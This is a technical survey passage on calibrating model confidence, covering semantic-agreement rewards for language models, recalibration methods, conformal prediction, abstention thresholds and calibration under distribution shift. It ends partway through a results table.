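In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that training a model's stated confidence calibrates only how the model reports its confidence. When they trained a Llama model with RLCR, it still gave different confidences to responses with the same answer. Their method, CSR, does not use the stated confidence and instead trains the model so that agreement among its answers indicates correctness.

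In training, the model answers each question eight times. A right answer earns the usual reward plus the share of the other seven answers that agree with it in meaning. A wrong answer earns only the share that disagree with it. Suppose five answers are right and three are wrong, and two of the wrong ones agree. With equal weight on both parts of the reward, each right answer earns 1 + 4/7, or 1.57, the two matching errors earn 0.86 each, and the third error earns 1. A repeated error therefore earns less than a unique one. When nearly all answers are wrong, the agreement part would mostly reward variety, so Yu and colleagues give it little weight at first and increase the weight during training.

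Afterwards, the confidence is exp(−semantic entropy), which is 1 if all sampled answers agree and 0.5 if they split evenly between two meanings. The table compares averages over four question sets. Rewarding Doubt, an earlier method, trains stated confidence with only a calibration reward.

| Model and score | Untrained, agreement | Rewarding Doubt, stated | RLCR, stated | CSR, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
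| Llama, ECE | 0.173 | 0.197 | 0.163 | 0.108 |
| Llama, AUROC | 0.747 | 0.777 | 0.702 | 0.834 |
| Qwen, ECE | 0.259 | 0.122 | 0.199 | 0.111 |
| Qwen, AUROC | 0.788 | 0.760 | 0.703 | 0.868 |
| Mistral, ECE | 0.201 | 0.133 | 0.184 | 0.130 |
| Mistral, AUROC | 0.743 | 0.802 | 0.675 | 0.805 |

CSR has the best averages for all three models, although its lead over Rewarding Doubt on Mistral is negligible. Rewarding Doubt improved Mistral's calibration but lowered its accuracy, which fell from 42% to 19% on one set of search questions. Damani and colleagues describe this danger for rewards that ignore correctness.

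The comparison with RLCR is uneven because CSR needs several sampled answers per question, while RLCR needs only one. Agreement among the untrained models' answers already had a higher AUROC than RLCR's stated confidence in all three cases, so part of CSR's advantage comes from sampling rather than training. CSR provides no confidence measure when only one answer is generated per question.

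## How can a cheap score be turned into a calibrated probability?

Most confidence measures that take little compute need recalibration before anyone can read them as probabilities. Recalibration leaves the model unchanged and uses a set of inputs with known answers to fit a function that turns the model's score into a probability. Applying this function to a new prediction adds only a few arithmetic operations.

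The correction should be fitted on held-out inputs, which the model did not train on, because networks are usually too confident on their training data. Guo and colleagues explain that once a network classifies almost all its training images correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by raising its confidence. They saw the effect in a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100. Late in training, its error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its loss on the same images rose, which means its probabilities got worse even though it classified more images correctly. A correction fitted on the training images would have changed little, because the network's high confidence would have looked justified there.

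### Four ways to fit the function

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a single number T before the softmax:

probability of class k = exp(z_k/T) ÷ Σ exp(z_j/T)

This is the same temperature that controls sampling in a language model. For logits of 4, 1 and 0, the top probability is 0.94 at a temperature of 1 and 0.74 at a temperature of 2. If the classifier is right on about three quarters of such inputs, a temperature of 2 is the better choice. Fitting T means finding the value that minimises the average of −ln p over the held-out inputs, where p is the probability given to the correct class. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change which one is largest, so the classifier's answers stay the same.

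Platt scaling applies to a single score z, such as a probe's output, and fits two numbers:

P(right) = σ(az + b), where σ(u) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−u))

The offset b can correct a bias that no temperature can. In an earlier example, the raw log-odds were 0, 6 and 12 when the correct values were −2, 0 and 2. Platt scaling recovers the correct values with a = 1/3 and b = −2, whereas any temperature would leave the first value at 0.

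Histogram binning sorts held-out answers into bins by score, then uses the share of correct answers in each bin as the probability for new answers that fall in it. It assumes nothing about the shape of the curve relating score to probability, but each bin needs enough answers for a precise estimate. If the true rate in a bin is 80%, the share measured from 100 answers has a standard error of 4 percentage points. Reducing that to 1 point takes 1,600 answers per bin, or 24,000 for fifteen equally full bins.

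Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, choosing the positions and heights of the steps to minimise the squared error. Suppose five answers, in order of rising confidence, are wrong, right, wrong, right and right. The algorithm starts with 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 and averages neighbours that are out of order, which gives 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The method needs a lot of labels because, with so few, it assigns probabilities of 0 and 1 based on only one or two answers.

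| Method | Calibrated probability | Fitted numbers | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | softmax of z/T | 1 | fewest |
| Platt scaling | σ(az + b) | 2 | few |
| Histogram binning | share of right answers in the bin | 1 per bin | at least 100 or so per bin |
| Isotonic regression | height of the step at that score | 1 per step, with the number of steps depending on the data | most |

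Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that temperature scaling, the simplest of these, was often the most effective on image and document classifiers. But it can only make all predictions sharper or flatter together. With three classes, for example, no temperature can bring the top probability below 1/3, even for a group of inputs on which the classifier is nearly always wrong.

### What recalibration can't change

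A strictly increasing function, such as Platt scaling with a > 0, keeps the scores in the same order, so it doesn't change AUROC. A confidence measure with an AUROC of 0.55 will still have 0.55 afterwards.

Such a measure can become perfectly calibrated, but only if its probabilities stay close to the base rate. Suppose a model is right on 62% of the answers in the upper half of the scores and 58% in the lower half. Recalibration should output 0.62 and 0.58. The calibration error is then zero, and the Brier score is 0.2396, compared with 0.24 for always predicting 0.6. Recalibration can remove the reliability term in Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score, but a strictly increasing function can't add resolution.

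Isotonic regression creates ties between scores, and histogram binning can reverse the order of two bins if the higher scores are less accurate. Both can therefore change AUROC, although usually not by much when the original ranking was sensible.

Temperature scaling uses all the logits instead of a single score, so it can change which of two predictions is more confident, but only if there are more than two classes. Suppose a classifier gives its top class 0.65 on one input and seven other classes 0.05 each, and on a second input gives two classes 0.6 and 0.4. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. The top probabilities become 0.34 and 0.55, so the second prediction is now more confident than the first.

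### One temperature for many wordings

In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) used a single temperature to recalibrate confidence in the meaning of an answer. They fitted the temperature to the tokens of the reference answers to about 60,000 questions. They then sampled ten answers per test question at that temperature, grouped them by meaning, and measured confidence in several ways. One was to add up the length-normalised probabilities of the answers in each group and divide by the total for all groups.

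The table shows the results of this measure for Qwen2.5-7B. The calibration error is similar to ECE, but every bin holds the same number of answers. The "fixed" columns give the better of the results at the two temperatures used in earlier work, 0.5 and 1.

| Questions | Calibration error, fixed | Calibration error, fitted | AUROC, fixed | AUROC, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.159 | 0.066 | 0.831 | 0.870 |
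| Natural Questions | 0.318 | 0.084 | 0.747 | 0.799 |
| SQuAD | 0.047 | 0.060 | 0.654 | 0.702 |

The improvement in AUROC is consistent with the rule about increasing functions, because changing the temperature preserves only the order of the possible next tokens at one position. The probability of an answer is a product over many positions, and the probability of a meaning is a sum over many answers, so confidence in a meaning at the new temperature is not an increasing function of confidence at the old one. A higher temperature lowers confidence more for a meaning with seven alternatives than for a meaning with one, as in the classifier example.

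Lamb and colleagues took the final answer from the most confident group, so the temperature also changes which answers the model gives, and the two AUROC columns are based on partly different answers. In another test, they held the answer fixed by using semantic entropy to predict whether a separately generated answer was right. With the same probabilities, the fitted temperature raised AUROC only from 0.833 to 0.844 on TriviaQA and lowered it from 0.745 to 0.737 on Natural Questions. On SQuAD the gain remained (0.653 to 0.717).

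Calibration did not improve on SQuAD, where the model can read the answer in a supplied passage. Qwen got 94% of these questions right and was already well calibrated. On Natural Questions, the fitted temperature improved calibration for all three models that Lamb and colleagues tested. On TriviaQA it clearly helped Qwen, but for the Llama and Mistral models most measures were about as well calibrated at a fixed temperature of 0.5, and some were better. More flexible corrections mostly did worse, including a small network that chose a separate temperature for every token. Lamb and colleagues suspect that this network mainly learned to fit punctuation and other filler, since its training loss fell almost to zero without a matching gain on meanings. Recalibration takes little compute, but all these measures need ten samples per question.

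### From familiarity to a probability

Platt scaling works just as well on a familiarity score. Let d be the distance from an input's hidden state to the nearest cluster of training examples, and suppose the fit on held-out inputs is

P(right) = σ(3 − 0.2d)

An input at a distance of 5 then gets a probability of 0.88, one at 12.7 gets 0.61, and one at 20 gets 0.27. Both very high and very low likelihoods can indicate an unfamiliar input, so for a likelihood it makes more sense to use the gap between the input's log-likelihood and the training average.

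The same regression can combine familiarity with output confidence. Let p be the classifier's top probability and suppose the fit is

P(right) = σ(0.5 + 0.8 ln(p/(1 − p)) − 0.1d)

A classifier output of 0.9 becomes 0.85 at a distance of 5 and 0.56 at a distance of 20. The combined score can have a higher AUROC than either the classifier output or the distance alone, because both affect how inputs are ranked.

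The labelled examples have to include unfamiliar inputs. If all the examples lie at distances between 3 and 8, the 0.56 at a distance of 20 is an extrapolation, and the regression's output does not show this. The unfamiliar inputs should also be of the kind expected in use, since a model may do well on pencil sketches and badly on species it has never seen, even at the same distance.

### Using the examples in the prompt as labels

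*Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) describes a way to calibrate a classifier without collecting labels for each new task, provided the prompt already contains labelled examples. Suppose a prompt lists ten product reviews with their labels and then a new review. As the language model processes the prompt, it also predicts the third label from the third review and the two examples before it. Comparing such predictions with the actual labels shows where the model was right, so the examples serve as a small validation set.

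Dhar and colleagues' calibrator, CalibFormer, is a transformer with 0.61 million parameters. For each example, it receives the model's two highest class probabilities. It also receives whether the model got the previous example right, the probability the model gave to that example's true label, and the squared error of that probability. It outputs the probability that the model's answer to the current example is right. To adjust the probabilities of the other classes, Dhar and colleagues find the temperature at which the top probability equals this output. For logits of 4, 1 and 0 and an output of 0.74, that temperature is 2.

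They trained CalibFormer on three language models and ten tasks, and tested it on four other models and up to eight other tasks, including answering medical questions and detecting toxic comments. The table gives the average smoothed ECE when the examples in the prompt were chosen at random.

| Model | Uncalibrated | One temperature, fitted to the prompt's examples | CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
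| Phi-4-mini | 0.257 | 0.091 | 0.072 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.209 | 0.075 | 0.055 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.122 | 0.067 | 0.045 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.102 | 0.075 | 0.049 |

A single temperature fitted to a handful of examples gave most of the improvement, although fitting it this way required extra predictions with different sets of examples in the prompt. Using a transformer instead of a simpler model also made little difference. Averaged over three of the models, with 5 to 15 examples per prompt, CalibFormer had an ECE of 0.054, compared with 0.057 for a logistic regression on summary statistics of the same predictions. Isotonic regression had an ECE of 0.111, which Dhar and colleagues attribute to its need for more data.

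The important step seems to be learning from many tasks how a model's record on a few examples predicts its next answer. When Dhar and colleagues also gave the calibrator a numerical representation of each input's text, its ECE on new tasks rose to 0.085, presumably because it had learned cues specific to the training tasks. Probes on hidden states have a similar problem with new subjects.

CalibFormer comes with no guarantee, and it slightly worsened calibration in a few cases where the model was already well calibrated. It also needs a fixed list of possible labels and their probabilities, so it does not apply to written answers.

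### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, gives a guarantee of a different kind. It outputs a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, works as follows for a classifier:

1. Set aside n labelled examples that played no part in training. Take n = 99.
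2. For each one, compute a score that is high when the model did badly, such as 1 minus the probability of the true class.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. Here it is the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new input, include every class whose score would be 0.85 or less, which means every class with a probability of at least 0.15.

At a temperature of 2, the logits of 4, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10, so the set contains the first two classes.

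If the new example comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true class. This guarantee doesn't depend on what the scores mean, so it holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, although a poor model produces large sets. The argument fails when the data change, because the new example then no longer comes from the same source as the others.

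The 90% is an average over cases. If 80% of a hospital's patients are easy cases, and the set contains the right diagnosis for 95% of them but only 70% of the hard cases, the overall coverage is 90%. A patient with a hard case then has a 30% risk that the set misses the right diagnosis. Sets with only one class are also a selected group of cases, with their own success rate, which may not be 90%. One can run the procedure separately for groups named in advance, such as age bands, but each group then needs its own labelled examples.

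The average is also taken over the random draw of examples in step 1. The long-run coverage of any one threshold therefore varies around 90%, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points for 99 examples and about 1 point for 999.

When a language model writes free-form answers, there are too many possible answers to list, so the set can only contain answers the model has generated. If none of the sampled answers is right, no threshold will put the right answer in the set.

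### When to abstain

A calibrated probability makes it easy to decide when a system should withhold its answer. Suppose a wrong answer counts as a loss of 100 and a human review as a loss of 5. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected loss from giving it is 100(1 − p), so the system should answer only when p is above 0.95.

Without calibrated probabilities, one can still set a threshold by finding the lowest score above which accuracy on held-out answers meets the target. It is wise to check that accuracy on a second held-out set, because a threshold chosen for its good results on the first set will look slightly better there than it is.

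*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) gives an example in which a model assigned each of 10,000 hospital stays to one of twelve care pathways. The system acts on an assignment only if confidence in it reaches a threshold.

| Threshold | Share of stays above it | Accuracy above it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 34.8% |
| 0.2 | 84% | 38.7% |
| 0.4 | 23% | 64.3% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 86.4% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 93.0% |
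| 0.95 | 0.9% | 98.6% |

Accuracy rises at every step, but reaching 93% requires sending 97% of the stays to a person. The last row is also based on only about 90 stays, so one more error would lower its accuracy by about a percentage point.

Abstaining more often does not always make the remaining answers more accurate. Suppose a model gives 100 answers: 40 with low confidence, of which 20 are right; 40 with medium confidence, of which 36 are right; and 20 with high confidence, of which 15 are right. Accuracy is 71% overall and rises to 85% when the system withholds the low-confidence answers, but falls to 75% when it also withholds the medium-confidence ones. This can happen even when the confidence measure ranks answers fairly well overall, as it does here, with an AUROC of 0.67.

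Doku proves that accuracy never falls as the threshold rises if and only if, for every pair of values a < b, answers with confidence between a and b are right no more often than answers with confidence above b. The accuracy above a is a weighted average of the accuracy between a and b and the accuracy above b, so raising the threshold from a to b can lower accuracy only if the answers it removes were right more often than the ones it keeps. Doku calls the condition straightforward and says it is useful as a check on held-out data before anyone relies on a threshold.

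When the check fails, the cause may be a badly constructed score. Doku scored online advertising sessions using hand-chosen weights on their features, and 9.3% of the low-confidence sessions led to a purchase or similar outcome, compared with 6.9% of the medium-confidence ones. A logistic regression on the same features put the groups in the right order. If the reversal in the 100 answers above is real and not chance, histogram binning could also correct it by giving the medium group 0.90 and the high group 0.75, whereas a strictly increasing function would keep the groups in the wrong order.

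In other cases the score measures the wrong thing. Doku trained a model on film ratings from MovieLens and used the number of ratings already available, a kind of familiarity, as the confidence measure. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error, lower is better) in the predictions that remain after discarding the least confident ones.

| Test and confidence measure | None discarded | 10% | 15% | 25% |
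|---|---|---|---|---|
| New users, number of ratings | 1.057 | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.012 |
| Later ratings, number of ratings | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.028 | 1.035 |
| Later ratings, discarding at random | 1.027 | 1.026 | 1.024 | 1.028 |
| Later ratings, disagreement of five models | 1.024 | 1.008 | 1.003 | 1.001 |

For new users, the main difficulty is a lack of data, which the number of ratings for a film indicates reasonably well. For later ratings by existing users, discarding up to 10% of predictions helped slightly, but discarding more made the remaining ones worse. Doku attributes this to changing tastes, since a long record of someone's old preferences doesn't show whether they still hold. Disagreement among five models worked much better but takes five times as much computation.

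Combining scores did not solve the problem. A logistic regression on the number and recency of ratings had an error of 1.043 after discarding 25%, which was worse than discarding nothing. Recency alone gave 1.018. These differences are small and come from one split of one data set, but the rise from 1.021 to 1.035 is several times larger than the variation from discarding at random.

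## Do the measures hold up when the data change?

A temperature or threshold fitted on held-out data suits only data of the same kind. Once a model is in use, its inputs change when lenses get dirty, hospitals buy new scanners or people ask about new subjects. To test how such changes affect confidence measures, researchers train and calibrate a model on clean data, then track its accuracy and confidence on data that are increasingly different.

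Images suit this test because a program can corrupt them by controlled amounts without changing the correct label, so researchers can still count errors. CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, for example, contain copies of standard test images with noise, blur, fog or compression added at five levels. Lower accuracy doesn't by itself make a model miscalibrated. If accuracy drops from 95% to 70%, the model can still be calibrated if its mean confidence also drops to 70%. If mean confidence drops only to 90%, the ECE is at least 0.20, because the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins can't be smaller than the gap between their overall averages.

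Other tests replace photographs with sketches, midday with dusk in a driving simulator, or one set of exam questions with another.

### The 2019 comparison

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) reports the comparison that most later work builds on. It tests methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images distorted in 16 ways, at five levels each. The methods include the top softmax probability, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of ten networks, and variational inference, which learns a range of plausible values for every weight.

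Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as the distortion grew. On slightly distorted images the methods had similarly low ECEs, and on heavily distorted ones the ensembles had the lowest. Temperature scaling had a low ECE at first, but it rose considerably with the distortion. Temperature scaling still beat the uncorrected network, though ensembles and dropout tended to do better. On rotated and shifted handwritten digits, its Brier score was worse than that of nearly every method except the uncorrected network.

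Networks with twice as many filters did no better than the original networks on heavily distorted images, so the ensembles' advantage did not come from size alone.

Performance on clean data was a poor predictor of performance under shift. On the digits, variational inference had the lowest accuracy on clean test images but by far the best Brier score once the shift was large. Methods that detected foreign images well were also not always well calibrated on distorted ones. When the CIFAR-10 networks received photographs of house numbers, temperature scaling produced the highest entropy of all the methods, which is desirable for images outside the training classes, although its calibration had fallen behind on distorted photographs of animals and vehicles.

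### Single-pass methods under gradual shift

Single-pass methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs would be more convenient than ensembles, which need several passes, if they performed as well. Most earlier studies of these methods tested only whether they detect foreign images. In 2022, Postels and colleagues tested them on gradual shifts in the data.

Postels and colleagues use "calibration" in an unusual sense. Most single-pass methods output a distance or a log-density, not a probability that can be compared with accuracy. The researchers therefore measured how well each score separates right predictions from wrong ones, using AUROC and a second measure, rAULC. To compute rAULC, they sort the predictions from least to most uncertain. For every share of predictions kept, they divide the accuracy of that share by the overall accuracy. They then average these ratios, subtract 1, and divide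 by the result for a perfect ordering. A perfect ranking scores 1, a random one scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

Both numbers measure how well confidence ranks the answers. Calibration doesn't guarantee this, although Postels and colleagues describe ranking ability as a relaxation of calibrated probabilities. A measure that gives every answer the same confidence can be calibrated, but it can't rank them.

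The image classification experiments used ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and tested on images with 15 kinds of corruption. The experiments on semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, used corrupted street photographs from Cityscapes and scenes from the driving simulator CARLA. The CARLA networks were trained on midday scenes, then tested as the sun moved in steps from overhead to 5° below the horizon and the rain grew heavier in four steps.

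The table gives AUROC over clean and shifted data together. It includes SNGP, DUQ, DDU and three methods designed to keep more information in the hidden states. MIR trains the network to reconstruct its input, DCU first trains it to tell individual images apart, and PostNet fits a normalizing flow to each class.

| Measure | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Cityscapes | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
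| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | – | – | – |
| DCU | 0.794 | 0.750 | – | – |
| PostNet | 0.784 | 0.743 | – | – |
| MIR | 0.790 | 0.726 | 0.729 | 0.744 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

SNGP was the best single-pass method that Postels and colleagues tested. DDU did worse than plain softmax entropy everywhere, and on CARLA it ranked pixels slightly worse than chance, with an rAULC of −0.038. DUQ's training failed to converge on CIFAR-100 and on the street scenes.

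On the CARLA data, where the shift most resembles real driving, softmax entropy was about as good as any other measure, and it adds no computation. It was level with SNGP in AUROC and slightly ahead in rAULC (0.818 against 0.813). It also beat dropout on both measures, and the ensemble's rAULC was no higher. These results don't quite support Postels and colleagues' conclusion that SNGP is the only single-pass method that consistently beats softmax entropy.

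The same single-pass methods were competitive at detecting foreign images. Postels and colleagues attribute the difference to the hidden states, whose position among the training examples is related to whether an answer is right but also reflects much that is irrelevant to it. They point out that SNGP is the only method in the group that derives its uncertainty from the network's predictions.

Pooling the data across corruption levels should have helped familiarity measures, which makes DDU's results look even worse. Accuracy falls as corruption increases, so a score that tracked only the level of corruption would rank predictions better than chance.

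Making the networks preserve more information did not reliably help either. On rotated digits, stronger regularisation clearly improved the ranking only for MIR, with a rank correlation of 0.96. For DUQ the correlation was −0.83.

### Calibration error on corrupted images

Some versions of SNGP and DUQ produce outputs that can be treated as probabilities. *A Geometric Perspective towards Neural Calibration via Sensitivity Decomposition* (Tian, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) lists ECEs for them alongside its own method. The figures in the first five rows come from the paper that introduced SNGP, and SNGP's developers had an interest in the result.

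| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.023 | 0.153 | 0.085 | 0.239 |
| DUQ | 0.034 | 0.183 | 0.119 | 0.281 |
| SNGP | 0.018 | 0.090 | 0.025 | 0.117 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 | 0.116 | 0.050 | 0.202 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.010 | 0.087 | 0.021 | 0.138 |
| Tian, Hsu and colleagues | 0.018 | 0.067 | 0.027 | 0.081 |

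Corruption at least doubled the ECE of every method. SNGP roughly matched the ensemble with a single pass, while DUQ was worse than an ordinary softmax in all four columns.

Tian, Hsu and colleagues also offer an explanation of why confidence stays high when accuracy falls. A classifier's logit for class k is

z_k = ‖w_k‖ × ‖h‖ × cos φ_k

where h is the last hidden state, w_k is the weight vector of the class, and φ_k is the angle between them. The angles mostly determine which class wins. The length ‖h‖ multiplies all the logits, so it works like an inverse temperature.

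Suppose there are two classes, both weight vectors have length 1, and ‖h‖ is 10. Cosines of 0.9 and 0.1 give logits of 9 and 1 and a top probability of 0.9997. Noise then changes the cosines to 0.6 and 0.4. If ‖h‖ stays at 10, the logits are 6 and 4 and the top probability is still 0.88. If ‖h‖ falls to 5, the top probability is 0.73.

In ordinary networks, the length of the hidden state hardly responds to a change in the data, because training can raise confidence and lower the loss by making every hidden state longer. When Tian, Hsu and colleagues tracked networks during training on CIFAR-100, the angles for clean and noisy images diverged, while the lengths stayed close together. Calibration worsened most while the lengths were growing, which is a correlation, though the mechanism is plausible.

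Their remedy splits the hidden state's length into a part shared by all inputs and a part that can vary by input. After training, they adjust the shared part on clean validation images and reduce confidence further for short hidden states. The method still takes one pass. In one such network, the varying part averaged 0.73 on clean images, where accuracy was 95%, and 0.28 under Gaussian noise, where accuracy was 47%. But pixelated images had longer hidden states than defocused ones (0.50 against 0.46) despite lower accuracy (76% against 83%), so length doesn't track accuracy exactly.

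### Satellite images under cloud

Pretraining on large image collections has not solved the problem. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 encoders (networks that turn an image into a hidden state) on four sets of satellite and aerial images. Eight encoders had learned from satellite or aerial images, seven from everyday photographs, and one used random filters. They left the encoders unchanged, trained a linear classifier on the hidden states of each, and then added synthetic cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the images at five levels. They also searched 152 papers that present models for satellite and aerial images and found none that reported a calibration measure.

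| Condition | Mean accuracy, all encoders | ECE, satellite encoders | ECE, everyday-photo encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.84 | 0.034 | 0.038 |
| Motion blur, level 3 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Cloud, level 3 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Cloud, level 5 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Sensor noise, level 3 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.43 |

Nearly all the error was overconfidence. At level 5, cloud covers the whole image, so low accuracy is expected, but a calibrated model would also have had low confidence.

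Choosing the encoder with the best calibration on clean images would not have helped, because the ranking on clean images barely predicted the ranking under level-3 cloud. Swin-Tiny, an encoder trained on everyday photographs, was the worst calibrated of the 16 on clean images (ECE 0.064) and the best under cloud (0.09). The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.07, so about 54% of pairs kept their order, compared with 50% by chance.

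Lehmann and colleagues then tried three remedies. The first was temperature scaling, with the temperature fitted to 400 clean images. Under level-3 cloud, it changed the average ECE of the satellite encoders from 0.400 to 0.403, and that of the others from 0.241 to 0.251. Some individual encoders changed more. The ECE of Prithvi, a satellite encoder, fell by 0.066, while Swin-Tiny's rose by 0.069. The rise would make sense if Swin-Tiny had been underconfident on clean images, because the fitted temperature would then be below 1 and would raise its confidence under cloud too.

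The second remedy, an ensemble, lowered the satellite encoders' ECE under level-3 cloud by about 0.04 on average, and the other encoders' by less than 0.01. For Prithvi, it lowered the ECE by 0.026 at level 3 but raised it by 0.027 at level 5. Each ensemble consisted of five linear classifiers on the same frozen encoder, so, like last-layer Laplace, it can't reveal errors made in the earlier layers. The result therefore doesn't contradict the 2019 finding about ensembles of complete networks. The five classifiers were also trained with a different optimiser from the single one, so averaging may not account for the whole gain.

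The third replaced the linear classifier with a Gaussian-process one. Under heavy cloud, this roughly halved the ECE at similar accuracy, though half of the average error at level 5 is still about 0.25. On clean images, the ECE rose from 0.036 to about 0.108, so the linear classifier would be better for someone who expects mostly clear skies. The Gaussian process was also harder to train, and the first version gave unstable results for several encoders.

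As in the study of hidden-state lengths, overconfidence was associated with hidden states that changed too little. On a similarity scale where 1 means the arrangement of hidden states is unchanged, the satellite encoders averaged 0.82 between clean and corrupted images, compared with 0.61 for the other encoders. The satellite encoders lost just as much accuracy, so Lehmann and colleagues hypothesize that their hidden states lost information without changing enough to lower the classifier's confidence. However, Panopticon, a satellite encoder whose hidden states also changed little, was the least overconfident by their count of confident errors, and the two groups also differ in architecture and size.

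Discarding the least confident 10% of answers raised accuracy on clean images, but the gain shrank towards zero as cloud increased. Low accuracy explains part of this, because at an accuracy of 0.15 even a perfect ranking by confidence could raise it only to 0.15/0.9, or 0.167. The ranking itself also got worse. A second measure, which compares the ranking with a perfect one across all cut-offs and is best at 0, rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 under level-3 cloud.

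### New questions for a language model

For a language model, the data usually change in subject or difficulty. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) try to prevent overconfidence during fine-tuning instead of correcting it afterwards. They observed that calibration is best early in training and then worsens, while accuracy improves only a little. Their method, EUA-Cal, keeps a frozen copy of the model from the best-calibrated stage and adds two penalties to the training loss. One penalises predictions that move away from the early copy's. The other penalises predictions that differ from a second set of probabilities, based on how close an example's early hidden state is to the average for each class.

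Llama 3 8B was fine-tuned on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, then tested on ARC-Easy and three other sets. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE). IB-EDL is an earlier method that limits how much evidence the model can assign to an answer.

| Test questions | Ordinary fine-tuning | IB-EDL | EUA-Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.065 | 0.025 | 0.017 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 0.067 | 0.032 | 0.025 |
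| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 0.183 | 0.111 | 0.093 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.254 | 0.161 | 0.125 |

EUA-Cal roughly halved the calibration error of ordinary fine-tuning on the two hardest sets. Its accuracy was about two points lower on ARC-Challenge and one point higher on CommonsenseQA. Calibration still worsened considerably under the shift, with an ECE more than seven times as high on CommonsenseQA as on ARC-Easy.

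With ordinary fine-tuning, most of the overconfidence on ARC-Challenge would have appeared even without a change of questions. When Xie and colleagues trained on ARC-Challenge itself, the ECE on new questions of the same kind was 0.172, almost as high as the 0.183 after training on ARC-Easy. With EUA-Cal, the corresponding figures were 0.036 and 0.093, so the method removed most of the error when the training and test questions were of the same kind, and less of it when they differed.

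Xie and colleagues also trained image classifiers with EUA-Cal and tested them on corrupted CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. EUA-Cal had a lower ECE than most competing methods at every level of corruption. It needs no extra passes when the model is used, but it requires control over training, which users of someone else's finished model don't have.

### Why a temperature fitted on clean data fails

A fitted temperature stays the same when the data change, so the same logits always give the same probabilities. Suppose a two-class network often produces a logit gap of 4, and 88% of those answers are right on clean images. The best temperature for them is 2, because a gap of 4/2 gives a probability of 0.88. In fog, only 62% of the answers with a gap of 4 are right. The best temperature would now be 8, but the fitted temperature of 2 still gives a probability of 0.88.

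A confidence measure can lose its calibration when the mix of inputs changes, even if the relation between inputs and right answers stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.8 to some clear images, on which it is right 90% of the time, and to some murky ones, on which it is right 50% of the time. If three quarters of the images with this confidence are clear, the model is right on 80% of them overall, so the confidence is calibrated. If three quarters are murky, it is right on only 60%, although its accuracy on each kind of image is unchanged.

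A more flexible correction, such as isotonic regression, has the same problem because it also assigns one probability to each score. Adjusting for the shift requires some other information about the new data. Labels would be best, but unlabelled inputs are much easier to collect.

### Estimating the shift from unlabelled data

One proposal is to reweight the old labelled examples so that they resemble the new inputs. Each example gets the weight

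w(x) = q(x)/p(x)

where p is the density of the old inputs and q that of the new ones. In the example above, clear images have a weight of 0.25/0.75, or 1/3, and murky ones 0.75/0.25, or 3. The weighted success rate is then 60%, as it should be. Two methods called CPCS and TransCal fit a temperature with such weights, which they estimate by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones.

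Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, propose a simpler method, surrogate adaptive calibration:

1. Make five increasingly pixelated copies of the labelled calibration images, and fit a separate temperature to the original set and to each copy.
2. Compute the model's mean top probability on each of the six sets.
3. Compute the same mean on the new, unlabelled images. A random sample of 100 worked about as well as the full set.
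4. Use the temperature of the set with the closest mean.

A variant, surrogate temperature scaling, fits one temperature to all six sets together and needs no images from the new source. The table gives ECE for classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs and tested on sketches. It also gives averages over several tests on Office-Home (pictures of household and office objects in four styles) and VisDA (training on computer-rendered objects and testing on photographs). The Office-Home and VisDA classifiers were also trained on unlabelled images of the new kind.

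| Method | ImageNet-Sketch | Office-Home | VisDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.223 | 0.140 | 0.228 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.161 | 0.139 | 0.230 |
| CPCS | 0.388 | 0.139 | 0.223 |
| TransCal | 0.522 | 0.113 | 0.272 |
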